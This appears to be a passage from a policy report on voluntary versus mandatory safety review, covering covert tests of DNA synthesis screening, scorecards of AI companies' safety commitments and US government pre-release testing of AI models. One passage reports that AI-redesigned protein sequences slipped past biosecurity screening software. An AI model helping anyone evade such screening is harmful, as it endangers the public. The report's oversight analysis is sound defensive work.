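Pollution studies can detect fairly small effects because thousands of plants report their pollution every year. Product review yields far less data. Suppose serious faults turn up in 10% of unreviewed AI models and 5% of reviewed ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 430 models in each group. If developers released 40 comparable models a year and submitted half of them for review, collecting the data would take more than 20 years, and the last models would have little in common with the first.

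The estimated effects, whether the 15.9% increase or the "no discernible effect" of certification, therefore don't transfer to pre-release review. Emissions are a routine by-product that a firm can cut a little each year, whereas a reviewer who finds a dangerous fault in a product wants the firm to fix it before anyone can buy it. The accident studies are a closer parallel because they concern rare failures that also hurt the firm responsible. They are the more encouraging part of the record on Responsible Care. But a developer whose model helps a stranger commit a crime may suffer little of the harm, so its position is closer to a polluter's.

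The results on certification apply more directly to some AI schemes than to others. An auditor who confirms that a company has a procedure for handling dangerous capabilities does much the same job as a Responsible Care auditor, and might have as little effect. A government team that tests the model itself measures those capabilities directly, and the chemical studies don't show whether that works better.

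The findings on who joins probably carry over best to AI. In chemicals, the members were mostly big, well-known firms that would suffer if the public turned against the industry, and several frontier AI developers fit that description. Since a few companies build most frontier models, a scheme that attracted only the best-known ones could still achieve high coverage. But membership would be weak evidence of how careful they were. King and Lenox warned that a chemical company could point to Responsible Care after an accident as proof that it had followed accepted practice, and an AI developer could use a government review the same way after a harmful release.

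## Covert tests of compliance: ordering dangerous DNA

Researchers who studied Responsible Care had to infer firms' conduct from emissions data. An outsider can directly test the conduct of companies that make DNA to order by placing a covert order.

### What screening asks of a provider

To order synthetic DNA, a customer sends a company a text file containing a genetic sequence, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Scientists use synthetic DNA for many purposes, including developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. But the sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, and in 2002 researchers in New York State produced working poliovirus from synthetic material alone.

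Providers therefore screen orders. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the process from inside the industry:

1. The provider checks the sequence, usually with software that compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If the software finds a worrying match, the provider looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use.
3. The provider then decides whether to make the DNA. It can also report a suspicious order to the authorities.

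Many providers also check customers whose sequences are not flagged. The scheme is closer to a voluntary standard than to pre-release review, because no outside body sees an order before it ships.

### How the industry wrote its own rules

In an early covert test in June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of the smallpox genome for delivery to a house in London. He had taken scientific advice on making the piece as harmless as possible. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says that synthesis companies probably took the story as a warning that one misused order could damage the whole industry.

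That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices and lobby for sensible regulation. A 2004 US law had made synthesising smallpox virus without permission a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison, and it defined the virus so broadly that companies feared breaking the law by accident. The consortium worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

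In 2009 companies disagreed over how much checking they could afford. A group founded by German firms drafted a code under which human experts would examine the closest match to each order. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper system without human analysts, which would compare orders with a preselected list that the two companies would keep updating. Critics said this was weaker than the screening many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. That November the same two manufacturers and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a shared protocol for screening sequences and customers. By one estimate, IGSC members came to handle about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

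The US government could have made screening compulsory much earlier. In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which later reviewed the bird flu papers, recommended mandatory standards and a rule that federal money go only to compliant suppliers. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and required no new regulator. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly favored "soft" governance, arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to change.

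The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance eight days after the IGSC's launch. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (HHS, 2010), remained voluntary, as did a 2023 revision. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reported that consortium members were screening orders of more than 200 letters, but that people had begun to question whether screening was still feasible and effective.

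### The 1918 influenza orders

A team at MIT under the biologist Kevin Esvelt tested the screening system with the FBI's approval. The team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 providers, and 36 shipped DNA. The results describe screening as of October 2023, according to a press account carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that neither his team nor the companies had broken any law, because no law regulated DNA synthesis.

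The customer should also have raised suspicion. The person placing the orders had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory experiments. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), the delivery address was an office without laboratory space. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

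The same commentary gives the result for IGSC members, and subtraction gives the result for everyone else.

| Providers | Received an order | Shipped | Share that shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC members | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Other providers | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| All | 38 | 36 | 95% |

The industry said it wanted more regulation, and Esvelt told the senators that the IGSC had already asked Congress for it. He said the companies didn't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised buyers, but nobody told them which researchers and projects were legitimate. Two years later, Gammack called the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system".

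### What the result measures

A register would have listed the 13 IGSC members as participants, and the consortium could have cited its share of the world market as evidence of high coverage. Neither figure would have shown that 12 of the 13 would ship these fragments to this customer. A survey probably wouldn't have shown it either, since a company doesn't know when its software has missed an order.

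But a company that shipped had not necessarily broken its promise. The MIT researchers called their orders "lightly disguised", so a provider could have run every check in the protocol and still found nothing. Esvelt wrote in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that his laboratory obtained fragments even from companies that check orders. Providers often examine a customer thoroughly only if the sequence check finds a match, so a missed match could also explain why so few questioned the buyer. The 95% therefore includes providers that didn't screen, providers whose screening failed and perhaps some that noticed a problem and shipped anyway.

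A larger set of tests could separate these groups. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes one that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned for 2024 and 2025, in which different kinds of customers would order sequences of varying risk. For example, if a provider stopped a risky sequence from an established laboratory but shipped a harmless one to a doubtful buyer, testers would know that its sequence check worked but its customer check didn't.

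The MIT sample was also small. If the 38 providers were a random sample of the industry, the true share that would have shipped could plausibly be between 82% and 99%. For IGSC members alone, the range is 64% to nearly 100%. Only one company in each group didn't ship, so the gap between members and other providers means very little. The test found no evidence that membership made a difference, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

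It also describes a single moment, and providers may have improved since. But IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy published in June 2026, mentions that in 2025 its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. A single order can't show how common this was.

A delivery also does not prove that the buyer could have made a dangerous virus. Esvelt said the DNA his team received was enough to make the 1918 virus three times over, and that thousands of people had the necessary skills. Other biosecurity specialists, commenting on orders for much shorter pieces, have stressed that buying DNA is only the first step in a complicated process. Esvelt also said that the 1918 virus might or might not cause a pandemic today. This disagreement affects how much the failures matter, but not the finding that the companies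 shipped the DNA.

Naming a DNA provider that fails such a test would put pressure on it, as naming a factory with high emissions does, but it would also tell criminals where to order dangerous DNA. One goal of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, is to keep enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which providers might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Testers who respect that goal can't publicly shame individual companies, but they can tell the company privately, or tell a regulator if there is one.

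Researchers can also test the screening software without ordering anything. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could get past the software in computer tests. They didn't show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, which adds that someone must still make sure suppliers use such updates. A provider that doesn't install one could stay in a voluntary scheme with outdated screening.

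### From advice to a condition of federal funding

The government began to pressure buyers in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a rule requiring scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that follow the framework. The advisory board had proposed a similar condition more than 17 years earlier.

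The framework had little time to work before President Trump told agencies to revise or replace it, in a May 2025 order that also replaced the policy on risky pathogen research. The agencies missed the deadline by 15 months. Meanwhile, suppliers had to prepare for a stricter standard, due on 13 October 2026, that would require them to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even those that resemble nothing on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

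The White House published a replacement for the framework on 5 November 2026 and will phase it in by October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy as stronger in several ways. Suppliers must use screening systems that NIST has verified, check their customers and report flagged orders. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorised. A researcher who buys from an uncertified supplier can immediately lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

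Under the policy, NIST will also test both the screening systems and the suppliers with simulated attacks. The government previously relied on suppliers' own statements. Testing the two separately should help show whether a failure lies in the software or in how a company uses it. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, compared with the one in 38 that detected a hazard in the MIT test.

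NIST may not have the money for this work. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding, and that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts enough will arrive in time. Endy still regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back benchtop machines already in use but doesn't require them to.

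### Who pays for screening

Screening has become a heavier burden as DNA has become cheaper. Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that the price of genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because a possible match takes up a highly paid employee's time. Suppose one order in 100 needs $500 of an expert's time, or $5 per order on average. That is 2.5% of the price of a $200 order and 10% of the price of a $50 order. If the provider makes $10 on a $50 order before screening, the checks take half its profit, and a rival that doesn't screen can undercut it.

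A provider that skips screening may therefore win the sale while free-riding on the public's belief that the industry is careful. Gammack accepts that responsible companies sometimes turn down revenue, but expects that under voluntary guidance a provider will eventually choose profit over screening.

Gronvall argued in 2019 that a funding condition would turn screening from a burden into a commercial advantage. Suppose, for example, that federally funded laboratories place 40 of a provider's 100 orders. Screening those 40 costs $200 and protects $400 of profit, so the provider screens them. Screening the other 60 would cost $300 and bring in nothing unless private customers cared about screening. The November policy encourages providers to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing compels them to.

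The government could require certified providers to screen every customer, but some might then give up their certification. The provider in the example would earn $500 if it screened all 100 orders, and $600 if it gave up its federally funded customers and screened nobody. It would stay certified only if those customers placed more than half its orders. A provider that sells only to private buyers has no reason to join under either version, and a person planning an attack would have a strong incentive to order from it.

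A law that covered every seller would remove this choice, and many providers want one. A company that already screens would bear little extra cost under a binding rule, while its careless rivals would lose their price advantage. Such a company benefits from the prospect of a law, which doesn't fit the usual idea that firms behave well to avoid regulation. It may also hope for rules that suit it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulator, among the risks.

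Congress had not passed such a law by mid-November 2026. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in February that would make providers screen orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of legislation (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

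A US law would have some influence abroad. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that providers unwilling to screen would lose access to the world's largest market, and Hopkins notes that such requirements may spread screening worldwide through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. But a US law would put no pressure on foreign providers with no American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

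## AI companies' promises scored against the public record

An outsider can test a DNA supplier by placing an order, but can't get an unreleased AI model that way. To check whether AI companies test their models as promised, researchers therefore compare the promises with what the companies publish. They have mainly scored the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Several leading developers have also written their own safety policies, which they can change at any time.

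### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies' first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or help with something harmful. They agreed to pay particular attention to dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and models that can copy themselves, and to use independent experts for major releases. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, quoted a White House summary in which the companies promised to do this testing before release. The companies also agreed to share information about risks, report publicly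 on what models can and can't do, and protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model.

The Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that these promises didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A developer could therefore choose its own outside testers and release the model regardless of what they found.

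The promises about particular models also had a narrow scope. In July the companies limited them to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied them instead to models more powerful than the signer's own best. Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on a capability scale, and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company builds a model that scores 80, only the September wording covers it. If the market leader releases a cheaper model that scores 95, neither wording covers it, although it may be nearly as dangerous as the leader's best.

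The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The US government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but it didn't undo the commitments.

### How 16 companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each taken from the wording of the White House text. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

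The team used only what each company had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. It got no point if the documents were unclear or the team couldn't find any.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

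| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% |

The watermarking figure is misleading. The promise covered audio and images, but Wang and colleagues gave full marks to the half of the companies that didn't make models that produce either. Leaving out those companies' watermarking points lowers the combined score of all 16 from 53.3% to 50%.

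The paper also gives two averages for model-weight security, 17% and 22.9%. The difference matches the three points that its tables give Palantir, although its text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero. Either average is the lowest for any of the eight commitments, but companies had a good reason to publish little about their security, since the details would help a thief.

The red-teaming scores are the most relevant to pre-release review. Seven companies showed that they did internal red-teaming, and eight showed that they used outside testers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers on the White House list. Three companies (Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI) got the point for external red-teaming but not for internal. A company that brings in outside testers would be unlikely to do no testing of its own, so some of the zeros probably reflect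 a lack of disclosure rather than a broken promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were complying.

Vague promises were easier to keep. The White House hadn't said what would be enough, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for the promise to protect children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

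Companies described their own compliance even more generously. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared something that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security faults, but didn't say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

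The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for large AI developers, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. This looks like another selection effect. The members are large and well known, as the leading members of Responsible Care were, and they can afford staff to write reports. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models, so promises about model weights made little sense for them. The companies that signed first also scored higher, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies already had practices that suited the commitments.

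A good score doesn't show that signing changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to tell customers anyway, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, partly to show what they did because of them.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

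In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Several had also signed the White House commitments, but xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI had not. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that all 16 promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough.

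This went further than the White House text, because a bad test result was now supposed to stop a release. But each company set its own thresholds, as members of Responsible Care had set their own targets. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the European Union agreed at the summit to work together to identify thresholds for severe risks, so governments had no shared standard to offer the companies.

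The Seoul text also had a deadline. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* records that each company was to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. That summit opened in February 2025. An outsider can easily check whether a document exists, so this promise was much simpler to score than one to protect children.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists published frameworks from 11 of the 20 in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including a draft from xAI. Of the other nine, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and seven, including Nvidia, Mistral and Zhipu, had published none. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a total of 12, which would be 60% of the 20.

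The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, was more critical. It reported that February that most of the original 16 had failed to meet every part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, although Meta and xAI both appear on METR's list of companies with frameworks. The two groups measured different things, since METR recorded whether a company had published a document and said that listing one did not endorse its contents.

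In the press release for its report, Midas warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. The Seoul scheme did little to prevent this free-riding on a club's reputation. A company got the publicity when it signed in May 2024, nine months before it had to produce anything, and faced no penalty if it never did.

### The AI Safety Index

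The most recent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts on AI and its governance then gave letter grades against a fixed standard, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

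| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D- | D | F |
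| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | F |

Five of the seven companies covered here that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai still had none about 16 months after the deadline.

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies. Between the two editions, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Small changes mean little because the institute added two indicators on harm and a new grader joined the panel. The institute also lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

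Five companies answered the survey, but xAI didn't, for the first time since the index began. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit on that indicator and on any others for which the graders lack evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that merely publishes little.

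The index also can't verify companies' claims. Anthropic and Meta both said they had put most of their frameworks into practice, and the index records this on their word. Another indicator covers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company could keep every promise and still score badly on it.

### What the reports leave out

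The index is more useful on the timing of tests. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished their tests only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for some time. Testing at that stage can still prevent a dangerous public release, but it cannot prevent harm from the earlier internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use. That exposed it to specific criticism, but its rivals may have done the same or worse.

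Almost no company had independent experts review its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, which gives the testers a reason to stay on good terms with the developer but doesn't make their results wrong. No company had run a human uplift trial on the models the institute examined. These trials measure how much a model helps with a task related to a dangerous activity by comparing people who attempt it with the model and people who attempt it without.

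Some reports also omit whole subjects. xAI gave no results on whether its model could do AI research, an ability that might let AI systems speed up their own development. Meta left out tests of manipulation. Meta also promised in its framework to publish a document describing how each of its frontier models should behave, along with results showing how well the model followed it. By June 2026 it had not published a detailed document for Muse Spark, the model the institute examined.

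Promises to warn governments are weaker still. OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Under its framework, Google DeepMind will "aim to share" information with the authorities where this would help, if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses a serious risk to public safety. DeepMind judges both the risk and the usefulness of sharing, so it could keep this promise without contacting a government. But some of this reporting is no longer voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

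### When companies rewrite their promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company expects to need as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it published version 3.0, which replaced binding promises of this kind with recommendations for the whole industry that the company does not commit to following on its own.

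Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As in the race model, a developer that pauses alone falls behind, and the pause might not make anyone much safer if rivals would soon release something equally dangerous. But a pledge with this exception is weakest in a close race, when a developer has the most reason to cut its precautions.

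One of the index's graders wrote that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by weakening its promise to stop, and the institute urged the company to reverse the change. The graders still gave Anthropic the best mark of the nine for its safety framework. They credited it with detailed definitions and risk levels, and with plans for outside experts to review its risk reports and check that it followed its own procedures. Anthropic promised more outside review than its competitors did but had yet to show much of it, and graders also found "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

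Other companies had made similar changes. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The graders thought Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments built a lasting alternative.

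The same companies still speak in favour of restraint. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But their support depends on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

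The companies still publish and update their frameworks, but their promise to pause even if competitors don't has largely lapsed. Weakening a rule isn't always a sign of failure, since NIH also relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. But NIH did so after public debate and as evidence of safety grew, whereas the AI companies revised their own policies while their models were becoming more capable.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the companies' promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. The Seoul text let each company set its own threshold for unacceptable risk, so a company could avoid an open breach by raising that threshold.

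A company can even improve its score by rewriting its promises. Suppose a developer keeps eight of its ten promises, for a score of 80%, and then deletes the two it broke. Its score against the new text is 100%, although its conduct hasn't changed. To detect this, scorers have to keep the old versions and count deleted promises as not kept.

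## Government testing of AI models before release

Scorecards are limited to what AI companies choose to publish, but a government tester with a copy of a model can measure its abilities directly. British and American officials have sought this kind of access since 2023, mostly by agreement with developers. In 2026 the White House added a separate scheme for models that are good at hacking. It then signed an accord in which six companies promised to let outsiders audit their safety controls.

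### Access by agreement

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Press reports in 2024 said that several of them had not given the UK AI Safety Institute early access. The institute had no power to require it, and a developer with a launch date to meet had little to lose by delaying a test.

The American institute announced its first agreements with individual companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes these as agreements for research and pre-release evaluations. It adds that the earlier partnerships were renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives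 and the administration's AI Action Plan. Between the two rounds of agreements, the institute also dropped "safety" from its name.

By then, all but Meta of the five American-owned developers graded in the AI Safety Index had announced agreements with CAISI.

Within a week, the Commerce Department had taken its announcement of the new agreements off its website. Reuters found on 11 May that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). That site had general information about the programme but not the details of the testing arrangement, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. Microsoft, Google and xAI did not answer Reuters' questions. NIST had also e-mailed its announcement to subscribers, so the text survived,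 and nothing suggests that the agreements ended. But an agency can easily remove public information about a voluntary scheme, because no law requires it to keep a register.

### What the testers receive

Developers give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Safeguards are the training and filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of hacking tasks with safeguards and 60% without them. Ordinary users would get the 5% performance, but someone who stole the model or found a way around its filters could get the 60%. A tester who had only the public version could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

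Evaluators from several agencies take part, and some of the work happens in classified settings. This should help the testers, because people who know how real attackers operate can judge whether a model would be useful to an attacker. It also means much of what the testers learn can't be published.

A model without safeguards is worth stealing, so this kind of test increases the risk of leaks, which the joining condition did not address. A drug maker that sent its laboratory results to Dunlop's committee risked much less.

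### More than 40 evaluations

MeriTalk reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the agreements of August 2024.

The 40 evaluations may cover far fewer than 40 models, because CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times. Some of the tests took place after release, when they could no longer affect the decision to launch. Suppose developers with agreements released 50 models in this period. If each evaluation tested a different unreleased model, the developers would have submitted 80% of their models for pre-release testing. If the evaluations covered 15 models, and only ten of those were unreleased when tested, the developers would have submitted 20%.

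The total also doesn't show whether CAISI found any faults or whether the developers corrected them. It is good evidence that the office was busy and that some developers cooperated, but it has the same weakness as the FDA's register of engineered crops.

### Section 3 of the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Section 3 deals with the release of frontier models. It gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with these steps:

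1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good an AI model is at advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
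5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. CAISI, the government office with the most experience of testing frontier models by agreement, has no guaranteed place in the new scheme. The order doesn't mention it, although its parent body, NIST, is among those the lead agencies must consult.

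Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't easily decide for itself that its model falls just outside the rule, as it could in most voluntary schemes, so it has to ask. But a developer that never asks can truthfully say that nobody told it the model was covered.

The order's period of up to 30 days for government access ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* instead describes a request to submit models 30 days before release. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the order sets no length for the partners' access. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for a single day would still fit the wording, though the detailed framework may ask for more.

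The definition covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it if it had a separate agreement with the developer.

Section 3 has few provisions for what happens after a test. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but developers are not asked to correct faults or to wait for the findings. A developer could give the NSA full access, receive an alarming result and release the model on schedule while still complying with the order. Under the British drug scheme, by contrast, companies promised both to seek the committee's advice and to follow it.

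### The clause against licensing

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. A developer that refuses review could still face consequences, because another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the export controls that Washington used against Anthropic the same month.

The order also protects developers less than it seems to. It subjects the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, but a closing clause common in executive orders prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the United States. If an official leaked a developer's secrets, the company would need another law or a contract to seek compensation.

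### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry pressed for 14. The signed order set the limit at 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. BGR found one other notable change in this part of the order, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted.

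The joining condition shows why the companies cared. The table uses the same amounts as the earlier invented example, in millions of dollars, and changes only the length of the review. Each day of delay costs the firm $10 million.

| Length of review | Total cost to the firm | Cost not covered by other benefits | Fall in the chance of a law needed for the firm to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 950 | 850 | 42.5 points |
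| 30 days | 350 | 250 | 12.5 points |
| 14 days | 190 | 90 | 4.5 points |

In the five-firm industry of that example, each firm that joined lowered the chance of a law by 14 percentage points. All five would therefore join a 14-day or 30-day scheme, but none would join a 90-day one. If the real situation was similar, the drafters gave up 60 days of testing for a scheme that firms would use.

The calculation assumes that the developer could have released the model on the first day of the review. In practice, a developer runs its own tests in the last weeks before a launch, and the government could test a nearly finished version at the same time. The review might then cause no delay, as when the NSA read cryptographers' papers at the same time as the journals' referees. But officials would be testing a version that the developer was still changing.

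### The framework nobody published

An official confirmed on 3 August that the detailed framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order had directed the agencies to design it "with AI developers". But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing the next day, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, though the companies expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way.

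At the briefing, officials told a handful of firms that they wouldn't publish the framework's text. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry worries that firms left out of the meeting might not volunteer because they wouldn't know enough about what they were agreeing to. Those firms seem to have included most open-source developers, since *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left them out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right asked for the text to be published.

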